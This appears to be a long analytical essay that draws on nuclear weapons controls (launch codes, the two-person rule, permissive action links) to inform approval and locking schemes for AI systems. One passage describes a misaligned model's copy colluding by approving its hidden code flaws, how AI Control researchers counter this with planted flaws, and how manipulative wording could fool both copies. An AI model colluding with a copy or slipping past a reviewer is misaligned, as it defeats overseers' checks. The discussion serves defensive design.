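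The codes change too often for a submarine on patrol to collect new cards each time, so it presumably sails with enough for the whole trip. Those future codes sit in a safe at sea, and the Navy needs a way to replace them if it suspects that someone has copied them.

### Lost cards

The person carrying the card has often been the weak point in authentication. President Clinton lost track of his codes, and President Carter is rumored to have sent his to the dry cleaners in a suit pocket. After a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, hospital staff stripped off his clothes and threw them away with the card inside. Knight-Boyle writes that the FBI later recovered it from a hospital trash can.

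The Clinton story is hard to reconcile with a code that changes every day. If someone had to give the president a new card each morning, a missing one could hardly have gone unnoticed for months. One card may cover a long period, with only the valid entry changing daily, or the procedure may have been different in the 1990s. The published descriptions do not resolve the discrepancy.

Losing the card mainly threatens the "always" side. The risk on the "never" side is smaller because a stranger who found the card would also have to get onto a secure line to the command center, choose the right code and convince the officers listening.

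### A valid codeword sent by mistake

On the morning of February 20, 1971, radio and television stations across the United States received a teletype message ordering them, on the president's authority, to stop normal broadcasting. The National Warning Center, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, sent it through the Emergency Broadcast System. That system was for warning the public of an attack and had no role in launching weapons, but it used the same kind of authentication as launch orders. Stations held a list of daily codewords, and *For 40 Minutes in 1971, It Seemed the End Was Near* (Blakemore, 2017) recounts that the word in the message, "hatefulness", matched the one listed for that day.

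There was no attack. The center tested the system every Saturday by running a punched tape through a transmitter, and that morning an operator had picked up the tape meant for a real emergency.

The alert was much harder to stop than to start. A cancellation also needed a codeword, so that an enemy could not call off a real warning, and the staff could not find the right one. One early attempt reused "hatefulness". Six cancellations failed before a message with the correct word, "impish", went out about 40 minutes after the alert.

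By one estimate, only a fifth of the stations that received the alert followed the procedure in full. Some read the announcement and went off the air as instructed. Others correctly assumed that the alert was a mistake because it had arrived at the usual time for a test, but the same reasoning would have led them to ignore a real alert on a Saturday morning. WTIC responded better, according to the WTIC Alumni Site, which is run in memory of a former employee of the station. It checked the alert, established that it was an error and did not switch to emergency programming.

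The codeword correctly identified the message as coming from the Warning Center, but it could not show whether the center meant to send the message. A longer codeword or a digital signature would have made no difference, because the operator would have sent that too.

The remedies were therefore mundane. President Nixon ordered an investigation, and Hoffbeck (2020) reports that the center had to move the real warning tape from beside the test tape to a desk drawer five feet from the transmitter. The Federal Communications Commission suspended activation by codeword for well over a year. In the meantime, alerts went through the news agencies, whose staff first checked with the White House, which added about a minute. Written procedures for the system, held at the Ford Library, include a check tape to remind operators what they are about to send, and a separate telephone network over which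 the warning center confirms to the news agencies that an alert is real.

The telephone call is the most useful of these for anyone designing approvals for AI systems, because it lets a second person ask whether the first one meant it. The trouble with cancellations is also relevant, since a developer would have to decide whether an order to stop an AI system needs as much proof as an order to start it. Stopping a training run probably should not require as much proof, but an attacker who could forge a stop order might switch off a defensive agent just when it was needed.

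## The two-person rule and launch votes

In 1971, one operator started a national alert by using the wrong tape. Missile crews, by contrast, work under the two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to act together, so that an officer who is disturbed, bribed or mistaken cannot launch alone.

*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) notes that the term "two-person rule" covers several arrangements. Two people may have to carry out a physical step together, such as turning keys or entering two parts of a code. A second official may have to verify the order with the person giving it. Or a state may have two chains of command and send separate orders to the people who hold the launchers and those who hold the warheads. American missile crews follow the physical version.

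### Inside a Minuteman launch center

Two officers share each underground launch center. Their safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one. Once both agree that an order is genuine, they take out the launch keys and begin a countdown in which the commander reads out each character of the code and the deputy repeats it.

At the end of the launch procedure, the two crew members turn their keys together. The switches at Delta One were 12 feet apart, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, so one person could not turn both. In today's centers, Wiese explains in the Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*, the crew has to turn a key and three other switches at the same moment, which one person cannot do with two hands.

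The distance between the switches prevents an officer who kills or disables a colleague from launching. It protects less well against an officer who threatens a colleague into turning the other key. A second crew, miles away in another bunker, is much harder to threaten.

Air Force rules also require each of the two people to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so someone who can only turn the second key does not qualify.

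### Two votes out of five

When a crew turns its keys, it sends a vote to launch. A squadron has five crews and fifty missiles. Each crew normally looks after ten missiles but can send its vote to any number of the fifty. A missile launches when it has votes from two different crews. An airborne command center can also supply a vote.

According to Wiese, this addresses both sides of the always/never problem, because a single rogue crew cannot launch the missiles and a single crew cannot stop the others from carrying out a valid launch. Knight-Boyle goes further on the second point, noting that the missiles would still launch even if six of the squadron's ten launch officers refused the order.

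The two-vote rule makes an unauthorized launch unlikely while still allowing valid orders to be carried out reliably. Suppose each of five crews independently has a 0.001 chance of trying to launch without a valid order. Five crews form ten pairs, so the chance that at least two try is about 10 × 0.001², or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose each crew independently obeys a valid order with probability 0.9. The launch fails only if no crew obeys (0.1⁵ = 0.00001) or exactly one does (5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00045), so it succeeds about 99.95% of the time.

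Both inputs are invented, but they allow a comparison with other thresholds.

| Votes needed, out of five | Chance of a rogue launch | Chance that a valid order succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 200 | 99.999% |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.95% |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million | 99.1% |
| 4 | 1 in 200 billion | 91.9% |
| 5 | 1 in 1,000 trillion | 59.0% |

On these numbers, a three-vote rule looks better because it makes a rogue launch a thousand times less likely and lowers reliability by less than one percentage point. But the table assumes all five crews are alive. If an attack leaves only two launch centers working, a two-vote rule still gives an 81% chance of launch, while a three-vote rule gives no chance unless the airborne command center can supply the missing vote.

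The same worry may explain an exception. An Air Force officer told Wiese that one crew can't launch by themselves, but Lewis and Tertrais, citing Bruce Blair, write that a single launch center can fire up to fifty missiles in some circumstances. Both statements could be true if single-center launch is a fallback for a war in which the other centers have gone silent. In that case, the strength of the "never" side would depend on how the system establishes that the other crews are really gone.

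### The submarine version

A missile submarine has no neighboring crew to vote on a launch, so all the checks are on board. The captain and the executive officer each enter their own combination to open a double safe, which holds the authenticator card and the fire-control key. Lewis and Tertrais write that a launch requires the participation of four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. *This is the trigger that could launch a nuclear war* (Sagalyn, 2015) describes a drill on the USS Pennsylvania in which the weapons officer held the firing trigger.

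This is closer to four out of four than to two out of five, and any one of the four can stop the launch. If each obeyed a valid order with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the boat would fire only 66% of the time. In practice the four are far from independent, because they have trained together and spent weeks at sea together, and one of them commands the other three. That raises the probability of a valid launch above 66%, but it also makes the four signatures a weaker check on the captain.

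### Secret sharing

A Minuteman missile counts launch votes, and cryptographers can get a similar effect by splitting the unlock code so that nobody has it until enough people combine their parts. Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently devised ways to do this in 1979. Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* links the idea to a fear that a Soviet strike on the leadership would leave the arsenal intact but unusable. A group of commanders who held the code jointly could serve as a backup.

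Giving two people half the code each doesn't work very well. A thief who steals one half has much less left to guess, and if either person dies, the code can't be recovered.

Shamir's method avoids both problems. Suppose the code is 42 and any two of five commanders should be able to recover it. As with the authentication tags earlier, the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101. The person setting up the system picks a secret random number, say 17, and gives commander *x* the share 42 + 17*x*. The five shares are 59, 76, 93, 9 and 26.

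Commanders 1 and 2 can subtract 59 from 76 to get 17, then subtract 17 from 59 to get 42. Any other pair can do the same with slightly more work. Commander 1 alone learns nothing about the code, even with unlimited computing power, because for every possible code from 0 to 100, exactly one random number would have produced a share of 59.

On a graph, the shares are points on a straight line, and the code is where the line crosses the vertical axis. It takes at least two points to determine a line. To require three people instead, the designer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

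Blakley's approach is geometric, and the rules can be more elaborate. In Anderson's example, if the British prime minister is dead, two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals can arm a weapon. Each minister gets a point on a secret line that passes through the code, and each general gets a point on a secret plane that contains the line. Two ministers can find the code by reconstructing the line, while three generals, or two generals and a minister, can find it by reconstructing the plane.

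Secret sharing leaves some practical problems unsolved. If a commander dies and the deputy inherits the share, the deputy must not already have one. Whoever combines the shares learns the whole code and might keep it. Threshold signatures, developed later, fix this by letting each holder contribute part of a digital signature without anyone assembling the key. Another problem is that a stolen share works as well as one given willingly.

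### When checkers fail together

All of these figures assume that the checkers fail independently, an assumption Anderson questions. If five people each miss an error 1 time in 10, they will all miss it only 1 time in 100,000, provided their failures are independent. In 2007, several checks failed together at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, where airmen loaded a bomber with six cruise missiles carrying live nuclear warheads, believing them to be dummies. Handlers in the storage area had an out-of-date schedule. One ground crew didn't wait for the inspection to finish, and another didn't look through the glass portholes that would have shown the warheads. The driver called in the identification numbers, but nobody at the control center checked them. The navigator looked only at the wing without the live missiles. The plane flew to Louisiana and sat unguarded on the runway for nine hours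 before anyone noticed.

The five failures were related, because the airmen had replaced the official procedure with their own informal checklist, and people tend to check less carefully when they expect others to check.

Even a small chance of shared failure can outweigh the risk of crews independently casting wrong launch votes. Suppose a tenth of each crew's 0.001 chance of launching wrongly comes from something that affects all five crews at once, such as a defect in their training. That adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a wrongful launch, ten times the chance from independent failures. Requiring three votes, or even all five, would not reduce this added risk.

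Adding more checkers can make security worse. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued this about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written when experts were urging Congress to add more guards after the September 11 attacks. He identified three mechanisms. An extra guard may cause a common-mode error, one that defeats the other guards too, for instance by being an insider working for the attackers. Guards may shirk because they assume that others are watching. Managers who feel safer may take bigger risks. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system as guards were added, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation can show that the argument is coherent, but not how often real guards behave this way.

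Launch votes have a version of Sagan's problem even when crews are independent. Doubling the number of crews to ten while still requiring two votes makes it more likely that a valid launch order is carried out ("always"), but weakens the protection against unauthorized launch ("never"). The number of possible pairs rises from 10 to 45, which raises the chance of a rogue launch from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 22,000.

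A single cause can also weaken both members of a missile crew. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to a monthly proficiency test. By the end of the month it had suspended 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers for cheating or for knowing about it and not reporting it. If the base had paired its officers at random, nearly a quarter of its crews would have consisted of two suspended officers. The Air Force secretary, Deborah Lee James, blamed a culture in which officers believed they needed perfect scores to be promoted. Cheating on a test is very different from launching a missile, and the Air Force said that nuclear safety had not suffered. But the two-person rule relies on each officer being competent to catch the other's mistakes and willing to report them, and the pressure for perfect scores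 had weakened both in nearly half of the base's launch officers.

Blair, himself a former launch officer, wrote in a 2015 paper hosted by Princeton University that crew members had long slept on duty in violation of the two-person rule, and that their superiors knowingly ignored it. In the 1970s Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missile force, wanted fewer crews and decided to permit the naps. To compensate, in 1977 it removed the code that enabled the missiles from the launch centers, so that crews had to receive it with the launch order. This was sensible, because a code kept elsewhere is still a check on the crew member who is awake when a sleeping colleague can't be.

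The Air Force also screens launch officers through its Personnel Reliability Program to identify people who might launch without an order or might not turn their keys when they should. Screening lowers the risk that any one officer will do either, but it can't do much about causes that lie in the institution doing the screening.

Equipment can also be the common cause. In October 2010 a launch center in Wyoming transmitted out of turn and disrupted communication with fifty missiles for nearly 45 minutes, as Cronk reported in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (2010). Officials said the airborne launch system could have taken over in a real attack. That backup was valuable because it did not depend on the same ground network.

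### Dual authorization at AI developers

Security standards call the two-person rule dual authorization. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., March 2026), a preliminary draft, contains the most demanding version for AI companies. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, proposed for protecting model weights. It is meant to withstand the best-resourced state attackers, with perhaps a thousand skilled people and a billion dollars for one operation. The draft standard is voluntary and is intended to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

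Under the draft, two people must approve sensitive operations involving protected models or the cryptographic keys that guard them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian from the most heavily vetted of five staff tiers. Software must enforce the rule, either by splitting a secret between the approvers or by blocking the workflow until both approve. Two people from the top tier must also be present at all times in the rooms where protected systems run. Thiergart and colleagues justify these rules by arguing that private companies cannot vet their staff as thoroughly as a government can and should therefore rely less on any one person.

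The draft builds on a US government standard that suggests rotating the approvers, so that the same two people don't have time to conspire. The standard also warns about delay where safety requires an immediate response, which is another case of the always/never problem. Each company still decides which commands need two approvals, and could satisfy the wording by listing only a few. The draft treats a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider threat but leaves specific measures against it to later versions.

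Leading developers already describe some controls of this type. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that more than one person had to approve access to sensitive resources, including model weights. When Anthropic strengthened security for a new model in May 2025, it said its measures included two-party authorization for access to weights. Outsiders cannot judge from either statement how hard the control is to bypass.

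### Grok's instructions

Like its weights, a chatbot's system prompt is worth protecting. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator supplies before the user types anything. Changing a few sentences of it can change what the chatbot tells millions of people, and this takes no special hardware and almost no time.

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt in the early morning, bypassing the company's review process. It promised to add measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish the prompts. In a similar episode in February, Grok's prompt had included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading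 misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made that change without asking anyone.

xAI did have a second check in May, but one person could bypass it. A Minuteman officer cannot launch without the second key, because the missile will not accept the command. At xAI, the review was apparently a rule employees were supposed to follow, and the system accepted the change without it.

Better enforcement would not have prevented every failure. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the code around the chatbot, but did not call the update unauthorized. A second reviewer helps with such an update only if they can foresee its effects.

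### Three signatures on a false display

The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows that a properly enforced rule can also fail. On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from a Bybit wallet that required several people to sign each transaction. They did not need to steal the signers' keys or bribe anyone. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

The thieves had compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software, and used it to alter the web page where the signers reviewed transactions. The page showed a routine transfer to the correct address, but the transaction the signers approved gave the thieves control of the wallet. Three people signed it, and Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last.

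All three signers relied on the same page, so once the thieves controlled it, the second and third signatures added almost no protection. If the signers had been independent, and each had a 1 in 100 chance of approving a bad transaction, all three would have approved it one time in a million. The signers' own hardware devices were a separate source of information, but they displayed the transaction in a form that was hard to interpret. A better design would have had a second signer decode the transaction with different software, on a different machine, before seeing what the first signer had seen.

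Launch crews have the same weakness because all five crews in a squadron check the same message. If an order were sent by mistake with valid codes, as the 1971 alert was, all five crews could vote to launch. Voting guards against bad crews, but it does not stop good crews from following a false order.

### A second copy of the same model

AI developers can use another AI model as an inexpensive alternative to a human second approver. The easiest choice is a second copy of the model that proposed the action.

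The value of a second copy's approval depends on how often that copy fails when the first one has. Suppose a model proposes a harmful action 1 time in 100. With an independent reviewer that has the same error rate, a harmful action would get through 1 time in 10,000. If the reviewer misses half of the first model's errors, one gets through 1 time in 200, so the review only halves the risk. If it misses all of them, the review adds no protection, though the log will still show two approvals.

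A second copy of the same model offers some protection against random slips, because it can start without the long history that led the first copy astray and can be told to look for faults. It protects much less against weaknesses that come from the shared weights, such as a gap in the training data or a susceptibility to some kinds of manipulative text. An attacker who has found wording that fools the first copy has a good chance of fooling the second with it.

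Using a different model helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found that when two models both answered wrongly on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

Deliberate collusion is a separate problem. If a model has acquired a goal its developer did not intend, its copy has the same goal and so has a reason to approve the model's actions. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) studied a countermeasure for a setup in which one copy of a model checks another's code for hidden flaws. They mixed in code with flaws they had planted. A reviewer that wanted to let its copy's flaws through would have to tell them apart from the planted ones, or it would approve those too and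 expose itself. The method works only as long as the planted flaws are convincing, which becomes harder to ensure as models improve.

Thiergart and colleagues already apply a stricter principle to hardware. Their draft requires protected data travelling between buildings to pass through two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not compromise both. The equivalent for approvals would be a second check that fails for different reasons from the model. A human approver qualifies if they are not too tired to check carefully and do not rely on the model's summary for information. A program that rejects any payment above a fixed limit also qualifies, because persuasive text has no effect on it.

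## Permissive action links: coded locks inside nuclear weapons

The two-person rule depends on people, who may be asleep, frightened or mistaken. A permissive action link (PAL) backs them up with a coded lock built into the weapon. Sandia National Laboratories dates its first PAL to 1960. The immediate concern was American weapons in Europe, where an allied pilot might be sitting in a plane armed with a live nuclear bomb.

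### Where the lock sits

A nuclear weapon has to arm before it can explode, and arming takes electrical power. In a January 1961 memo, Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, proposed a small coded receiver that would interrupt the arming circuits, blocking this power until the right signal came in. Custodians would send the signal through a connector on the outside of the weapon. The receiver would be hard to reach, so bypassing it would require taking the weapon apart and reassembling it.

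PAL designers worried more about a thief bypassing the lock than picking it. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, quotes a weapons designer who thought that bypassing a PAL should be like "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". Some early PALs carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. Bellovin, a computer scientist, concludes from this that designers of any access control system should find the one path that every use has to take and block it there.

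The idea grew out of work on preventing accidents. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by a retired Sandia safety engineer, describes environmental sensors that let a warhead arm only after it went through the motions of a real launch. These sensors could not be used in demolition charges, which soldiers carry into place and detonate there. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that closed when it received a particular series of electrical pulses, so the pulses could replace launch motion as the condition for arming. His colleagues Leon Smith and Don Cotter told Agnew about Sandia's new safety components at a routine briefing in 1960.

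### Accidents and adversaries

Safety devices protect against fires, crashes, lightning and clumsy handling, while a PAL is a security device, meant to stop a person who wants to detonate the weapon and can plan how to do it.

A strong link is a safety switch that isolates the firing components from stray electricity and closes only for one specific signal. A weak link is a part that fails early, such as a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature, so a fire disables the weapon before damaging the strong links. The environmental sensors are also safety devices. The United States requires that an accident have less than a one in a million chance of causing a nuclear explosion. Two strong links meet this requirement if each has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and they fail independently.

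Stevens gives no such figure for PALs. He defines use control, the weapons laboratories' term for this kind of security, as the probability that an adversary who already has the weapon can make it explode. He says nobody can put a meaningful number on this probability because it depends on the threat. Engineers can burn and crush test components to see how they fail, but they can't run a test to find out what future thieves will try.

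Strong links and PALs also differ in their need for secrecy. A typical strong link responds to a sequence of 24 bits that designers chose because an accident is extremely unlikely to produce it. Bellovin notes that the sequence is unclassified. Hiding it would achieve nothing, because the strong link guards against accidents rather than people. A PAL code must stay secret because it gives no protection once the wrong person knows it.

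In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two 4-megaton bombs. One of them went through most of its normal arming sequence on the way down. According to the National Security Archive (2022), a group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, it did not explode because one switch was still on "safe". The switch protected against accidents, but it would not have stopped a bomber crew who wanted to arm the weapon, because it was there for the crew to arm the weapon with.

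Sandia keeps safety and use control in separate hardware and separate departments. Stevens explains that the two functions have conflicting timing requirements. A safety switch should let power through as late as possible, once the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target. A PAL should unlock as soon as a valid order arrives, so that the weapon is ready.

This caused trouble when the Air Force put the B61-5 bomb on aging F-4 fighters in Europe. The bomb had a strong link, but the F-4 could not send the necessary signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send it when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force instead bypassed the strong link when it loaded the bomb, so aircraft stood on alert in peacetime without one of the bomb's two safety features.

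### A sentry with a carbine

By 1960 allied aircraft in Europe were standing on alert with American nuclear weapons that American custodians supposedly controlled. That December Agnew toured the bases as scientific adviser to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The details are hazy, but at a German airfield the visitors reportedly found a loaded aircraft with a foreign pilot in the cockpit, guarded by one 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine. When someone asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot decided to take off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

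Agnew came home convinced that Sandia's coded switch could help. Three high-level committees studied the question in 1961, and some of their studies recommended no hardware, on the view that guards and procedures were enough.

In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (NSAM-160), President Kennedy decided on June 6, 1962 to buy locks for every nuclear weapon that the United States had sent or would send to NATO commands. This included weapons for both American and allied forces.

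A review by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, accompanied the order. Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, from easiest to hardest:

- stop a single psychotic individual
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle
- make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it by force.

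He thought existing measures already dealt with the lone individual, at least in part, and that the available locks would deter troops from acting without orders. But he did not think any lock could fully defeat an organized seizure until engineers developed a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. The early PALs could therefore restrain the people around the weapon but offered only a limited defense against a well-equipped thief.

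Wiesner also priced five options. Locking only the most worrying weapons, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft on alert, would have cost $2.9 million. Kennedy chose the widest option, at $23.4 million, which also covered weapons based in Britain and naval attack aircraft on carriers in European waters. Wiesner estimated that the work would be completed in August 1964. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the program top priority.

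### How the military came round

According to Bellovin, many officers resented the suggestion that American troops could not be trusted and feared that a lock would make the weapons less reliable. Sandia's engineers had already met the same resentment over environmental sensors, which they had called "goofproofers". Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel, as the National Security Archive recounts.

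The lock's name was also a concession to the armed services. Stevens writes that it was first called the "prescribed action link" and that the services insisted on "permissive". Bellovin gives the original name as "prohibited action link", which would make their objection easier to understand.

The worry about reliability had some basis. Wiesner believed the locks would not make the weapons less reliable, but he acknowledged that a weapon would not work if its code never arrived. The batteries and chargers for the early PAL equipment also developed faults in the field, and Sandia had to send engineers to Europe to deal with them.

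Bellovin writes that the generals came to accept PALs because the locks let them move weapons forward and spread them out, as they wanted to do. Soviet troops might capture a nuclear shell near the front, and a lock would keep them from firing it. Spreading the weapons out also made them harder to destroy in a single attack. PALs were meant for the "never" side of the always/never problem but also helped the "always" side, and that probably did more to persuade the generals than any argument about trust.

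PALs were installed slowly. In 1974, when Greece and Turkey clashed over Cyprus, Defense Secretary Schlesinger learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had none. Equipping them took about two more years. In 1981 roughly half of the American weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks, though Bellovin says that half of all PALs were mechanical. Wiesner had accepted mechanical locks in 1962 only as a stopgap for bombs that could not easily be fitted with electromechanical ones. The Navy's submarine missiles had no comparable control until 1997.

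### From three digits to twelve

The United States sorts its electrical PALs into lettered categories.

| Type | Code length | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | 3 digits at first, later 4 or 5 | Mechanical; two people can each know part of the combination |
| Category A | 4 digits (5 in some accounts) | Electromechanical switch for missiles; crews plug in a portable device to enter the code |
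| Category B | 4 digits | Works from an aircraft cockpit; crews can check the code, change it or relock the weapon |
| Category C | 6 digits | Limits the number of wrong tries, as late versions of B also did |
| Category D | 6 digits | Accepts several codes, including ones for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Similar to D, with a longer code |

The published lists disagree in places. Most omit category C, which may be only a late model of B, and none has a category E. The Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975), a declassified description of the locks then in use, covers A, B, a variant called B1, and D. Its catalogue date is doubtful because the text mentions the Department of Energy, which did not exist until 1977.

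Longer codes take longer to guess. Someone who could try a code every ten seconds, with no limit on tries, could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 28 hours. Trying all the six-digit codes would take nearly four months, and all the twelve-digit codes more than 300,000 years. Designers added a limited-try lockout partly because it can make even a short code hard to guess.

The change in category D was more useful to commanders. According to the declassified description, each of these locks has six separate codes, any one of which unlocks the weapon. A headquarters can therefore unlock a chosen group of weapons with one transmission while the others stay locked. If all the weapons had shared a single code, an order to fire a few artillery shells would have unlocked the rest as well.

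### Who holds the codes

Agnew's design did not determine who should know the code. A May 1962 government memo signed by Taylor listed, among the things the lock's designers needed to be told, which level of command would hold it. Wiesner answered that any level could. If circumstances demanded, headquarters could even give the code to the American custodian in the field, and the weapon would then be as ready, and as loosely controlled, as it had been without a lock.

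Cotter went to Europe with Smith to help devise the first system for managing the codes. He later explained that keeping the codes in too many places weakens control, but keeping them in too few means an enemy attack could destroy every copy and leave the weapons locked.

Giving the code to more command posts makes it more likely to survive an attack but also more likely to leak. Suppose each post has a 50% chance of surviving an attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the code in peacetime, independently of the others. With five posts, the code has a 97% chance of surviving and a 0.5% chance of leaking. With a hundred, it is practically certain to survive, but the chance of a leak is almost 10%. These inputs are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them much. The first few copies provide most of the protection against attack, and later ones mainly increase the chance of a leak.

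If Shamir's secret sharing divided the code among the same five posts so that any two could recover it, the code would survive 81% of the time. It would leak only if at least two posts leaked their shares, which has a probability of about 1 in 100,000. No public account establishes whether PAL codes work this way.

Bellovin writes that PAL codes are fairly widely distributed, including to air bases, but in encrypted form. He suggests that the launch order could carry the key that decrypts them. A stolen list would then be useless without the key, and a base could unlock many different weapons without receiving a long message. However, a single leaked key could decrypt a whole list.

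Someone also has to change the codes from time to time, and quickly if a leak is suspected. The current American system for doing this became fully operational in November 2001.

### Eight zeros

The best-known dispute over unlock codes concerns the Minuteman missiles. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' locks to eight zeros so that they could not hinder a wartime launch. When Blair was a launch officer in the early 1970s, crews used a checklist to confirm that nobody had accidentally dialed in anything else. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, told Blair that he had personally overseen the locks' installation. When Blair told him about the zeros, McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged". According to Blair, the locks did not come into real use until 1977.

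The House Armed Services Committee later asked the Pentagon whether this was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports the military's reply that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile.

Blair responded in his 2015 paper for Princeton University by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 manual shows a launch center panel with eight small dials and gives their normal setting as 00000000. A crew member unlocked the missiles by turning one switch, and the checklist had no step for entering a code. In 1977, Strategic Air Command took the enabling code out of the launch centers and fitted new panels. The 1978 manual includes a step for entering the code. The picture the Air Force sent to Congress showed the new panel.

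Both statements may be literally true. The 1973 manual describes the switch as making a "secure code" available to the launch equipment, and there was evidently a code to remove in 1977. One guess is that the missiles needed a genuine code already stored in the equipment, and the zeros were only a neutral setting on the dials. The Air Force's case would still fail, because on either reading a crew before 1977 needed nothing from outside the launch center to unlock its missiles, which is Blair's main point. The lock added no protection against the crew, although a launch normally still required a second crew's vote.

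According to Nextgov, Blair alleged that the zeros violated the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 directive. The directive's text applied to weapons in NATO commands, not to missiles in Montana, so the zeros did not violate it. In August 1963, the Department of Defense was still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding on PALs for these missiles (*Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963).

### What outsiders can know

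The detailed design of PALs is secret. Bellovin went through library books, Sandia's technical publications and documents he obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, and concluded that he still knew nothing definite about how the locks work. He reports that the newest model uses a microprocessor and may also have a mechanical part. Early PALs could be bypassed with difficulty. Bypassing a category F PAL is apparently impossible, but outsiders cannot test this.

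In 1971 the United States offered permissive action link technology to the Soviet Union, which declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people".

Whether PALs led to public-key cryptography, the mathematics behind digital signatures, is unresolved. A former chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency said at a retirement event for Gustavus Simmons, the Sandia mathematician, that Kennedy's order was the basis for the agency's invention of public-key cryptography in the 1960s. Simmons agreed. Bellovin found nothing in the order that clearly supports this, though he suspects that the need to prove who had sent an arming code might have led the agency to digital signatures. He also found no sign that PALs use public-key methods, and their codes of 6 or 12 digits would be far too short for them. Engineers built a public-key prototype in the late 1980s, but the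 military never deployed it.

The public record does support the simpler conclusion that a lock shifts trust from whoever holds a weapon to whoever holds its code. With a PAL on the bomb at the German airfield, the United States would have relied on the person who kept the code instead of on the pilot's restraint or a teenager's aim. If that person was the American custodian beside the aircraft, as Wiesner allowed, the United States would still have been trusting someone within a few yards of the bomb. In the Minuteman launch centers before 1977, the lock did not shift trust away from the launch crews at all.

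## Coded locks on AI chips and model weights

Researchers have proposed four kinds of lock that would do for AI roughly what a PAL does for a weapon, two on the chips and two on the model.

| Lock | What goes in | What the lock checks | What it releases | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiparty start control | A large computing job with digital signatures | Whether every required party has signed | The chips start the job | No prototype |
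| Offline licensing | A signed license for one chip | The signature, the chip's ID and the license number | A fixed amount of computation | Published designs and a commercial relative |
| Encrypted weights | An encrypted model and a report on the machine | Whether the hardware is genuine and runs the expected software | The key that decrypts the weights | On sale, mainly to protect cloud customers |
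| Credential-locked model | A secret key or a user's permission | Depends on the design | An ability the model otherwise withholds | Experiments on small models |

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) graded 20 hardware controls on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari based the grades on published work rather than new tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

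### Several signatures to start a training run

Sastry and colleagues propose modifying chips and their software so that a large job starts only when every required party has signed it. These parties could be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Each would review the job and sign it with a private key, and the chips would check the signatures before processing anything.

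In comparing AI chips with permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, Sastry and colleagues assume that unlocking a PAL takes several authorized people. That is true only if the code is split among them or a two-person rule is enforced. Chips that required signatures from several people would be stricter than a PAL, since no one could start them alone.

The signatories would have to know what they were approving, but some details of a training run are commercial secrets. A zero-knowledge proof might solve this by letting a developer prove a statement about a run without revealing the data behind it, though Ansari reports an earlier finding that such proofs are too inefficient at this scale. Engineers also adjust and restart long runs, so a signature that covers the exact code would require a new round of approval for every fix. Signing only a general description would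 avoid this, but the developer could then change the run after approval.

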